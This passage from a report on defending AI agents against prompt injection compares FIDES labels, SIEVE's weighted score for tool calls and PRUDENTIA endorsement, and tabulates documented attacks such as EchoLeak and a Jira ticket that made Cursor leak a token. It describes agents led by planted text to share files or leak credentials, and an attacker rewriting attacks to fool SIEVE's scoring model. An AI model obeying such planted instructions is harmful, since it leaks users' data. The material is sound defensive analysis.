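The same label would block a harmless sentence from the logs, such as one saying that the export file was too large. The list of five faults avoids this problem because the company can decide in advance that Paula may know which fault occurred. A choice between five values reveals at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, while a random 40-character key drawn from 64 possible characters contains 240 bits. An attacker would need more than 100 replies to extract the key this way, and would have to control the choice each time. However, Paula gets a standard explanation, and a person has to handle any fault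 missing from the list.

The company must also enforce both of FIDES's rules. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, a tool that sends data out had to satisfy only one of them. The support worker asked for a reply, so the decision to send one came from trusted data. If satisfying that one rule were enough, a draft containing the password could go to Paula.

The labels must also stay attached to text when it is copied between systems. If an integration files Paula's email in Jira under an employee's name, a system that trusts employees will trust her paragraph. Marking everything in that Jira project as untrusted is safer, but it blocks more actions on tickets that employees wrote themselves.

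### SIEVE and checking only the doubtful steps

A fixed plan works badly when the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent has to work out the right action from documents, emails and other material it finds. With IPIGuard, an earlier defence that plans tool calls in advance, attacks succeeded only 2.8% of the time, but the agent completed only 42.5% of tasks when there was no attack.

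SIEVE also starts with a plan, but treats departures from it as questions to investigate. From the user's request, a model draws up a graph of the expected tool calls and where each of their inputs should come from. An amount might have to be the $50 the user mentioned, or a value from a particular field of an earlier result. If a proposed call matches the graph and all its inputs match, ordinary software lets it run. Any other call goes to a second check, which calculates a score:

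score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Relevance measures how closely the agent's reason for the call resembles the user's request. A language model rates how necessary the call is for the task. Source is a rating of where the call's data came from, and risk is a fixed rating for each tool. SIEVE approves a call that scores 0.8 or more, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between.

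The weights make the score depend mostly on the language model's rating. A call that the model rates as useless can score no more than 0.3, so SIEVE blocks it. A money transfer has the highest risk rating but can still score 0.9 and go ahead without anyone's approval if its other ratings are high. A company could fix this with a separate rule that requires approval every time an agent uses such a tool.

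| AgentLure result | No defence | SIEVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, out of 320 | 33.1% | 5.9% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 100% | 97.5% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 47.5% | 43.8% |

On AgentDojo, SIEVE reduced the average attack success rate from 12.0% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, it completed 87.6% of tasks, compared with 89.7% for an undefended agent. Sending only doubtful calls to the second check reduced the number of these checks by 43% without reducing the number of tasks completed.

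SIEVE therefore preserves much more useful work than FIDES did, though the models differ and the figures aren't directly comparable. But it gives up the guarantee, because its second check is a language model, which an attacker can try to manipulate. When another model was given details of the scoring and rewrote each attack once, the success rate rose to 7.5%. One rewrite is a mild test, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacks on an email assistant became much more successful over repeated attempts.

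### When the ticket contains the steps

In all nineteen attacks on AgentLure that got past SIEVE, the user told the agent to carry out a task described in an email, calendar event or other outside text, and the attacker had replaced that description. In one case, the user asked the agent to follow the action item in an event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had changed the item to an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider, and the agent shared it.

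Nothing in the agent's context could have shown that this was wrong, because the user had left the decision to the event's contents and the original description was gone. Liang and colleagues conclude that the agent needs evidence from outside its context, such as an authenticated copy of the original. Asking the user may not help, since the user may not know what the original description was.

Operations staff often tell an agent to follow a runbook or do what a ticket asks. Designs that fix a plan in advance can't do this work, because the plan depends on text the agent hasn't read. FIDES lets the agent read the text but then blocks consequential actions. Many of the banking tasks it failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and Costa and colleagues regard these failures as correct behaviour. By their classification, about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks required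 the agent to choose its actions based on what it read, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

PRUDENTIA lets a person endorse the text instead. Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each of which requires approval. The person can read the email once and mark it as trusted, and the agent then does all ten jobs without asking again. This saves nine interruptions, and the person may read one email more carefully than they would check ten separate requests. But endorsing the email authorises everything in it, so if the person misses one false fix among nine genuine ones, the agent can apply it without asking. Endorsement therefore suits a short list from a known colleague better than a long ticket with pasted logs.

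A company can often avoid the problem for runbooks by storing them where only certain engineers can edit them and labeling that store as trusted. A quarantined model reads the ticket and picks a runbook from a list, and the agent follows the stored version. An attacker can still trigger the wrong runbook, which might restart a server at a bad moment, but can't write a new one. The fake runbook entries in Shah's cloud logs would have failed against this design because the agent would never take a command from the log.

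The remaining tickets require new steps, such as a customer's request to change several settings in a particular order. The agent can propose a list of actions for a person to approve before any of them run. Software can also check the list against rules that apply regardless of the ticket's contents, as CaMeLoT does with its approval rule.

### The documented attacks against these controls

The verdicts in this table are inferences from how each attack worked, since nobody reran the attacks with the controls in place. Human approval appears mostly in the third column because it works only if the person notices something wrong.

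| Attack | Would have stopped it | Would only have reduced the risk or damage | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak email to Microsoft 365 Copilot | Blocking all outside image requests, including those through services that forward them | Letting Copilot search fewer files and messages | The data left in the address of an image |
| Jira ticket that made Cursor leak a token | Blocking both unknown web addresses and ticket comments | Approval of each web request | Cursor could send the token by either route |
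| Support ticket processed through Atlassian's MCP server | Reader labels on replies, or no permission to write to tickets | Approval of each reply | The stolen data left in the ticket itself |
| Supabase tokens copied into a ticket thread | A database role that can read only tickets | Read-only mode, which leaves Cursor's web requests open | An agent that can't read the tokens can't copy them |
| Hidden instructions in a document uploaded to Rovo | Blocking web addresses that the agent composes | Connecting fewer services | The stolen text had to become part of an address |
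| SearchLeak and RovoBlast links | Blocking outside requests, including forwarded ones | Narrower access for the user | Labels of origin would have failed, because the instructions arrived as the user's own request |
| Fake Sentry error that made coding agents run a package | Refusing to run commands that come from error reports | A sandbox that contains no cloud credentials | Anyone could write the error, and the package ran with the developer's access |
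| Planted text in Cloudflare's firewall log | Read-only access to DNS settings | Approval of each DNS change | The change went through a permitted connection, so an outbound block might have done nothing |
| Windows login that put a false computer name in a summary | Having software copy the name from the original event | Approval before isolating a computer | The harm came from a false statement, which needs no tool |
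| Log-To-Leak's hostile logging tool | Reader labels that keep other servers' data from the new server | Approval of each extra call | CaMeL and FIDES trust tool descriptions, so labels of origin wouldn't have flagged the instruction |
| Salesloft Drift theft | A token limited to the records the chatbot needed | Accepting the token only from known addresses | The thieves used the token directly, so limits on an agent's behaviour had no effect |
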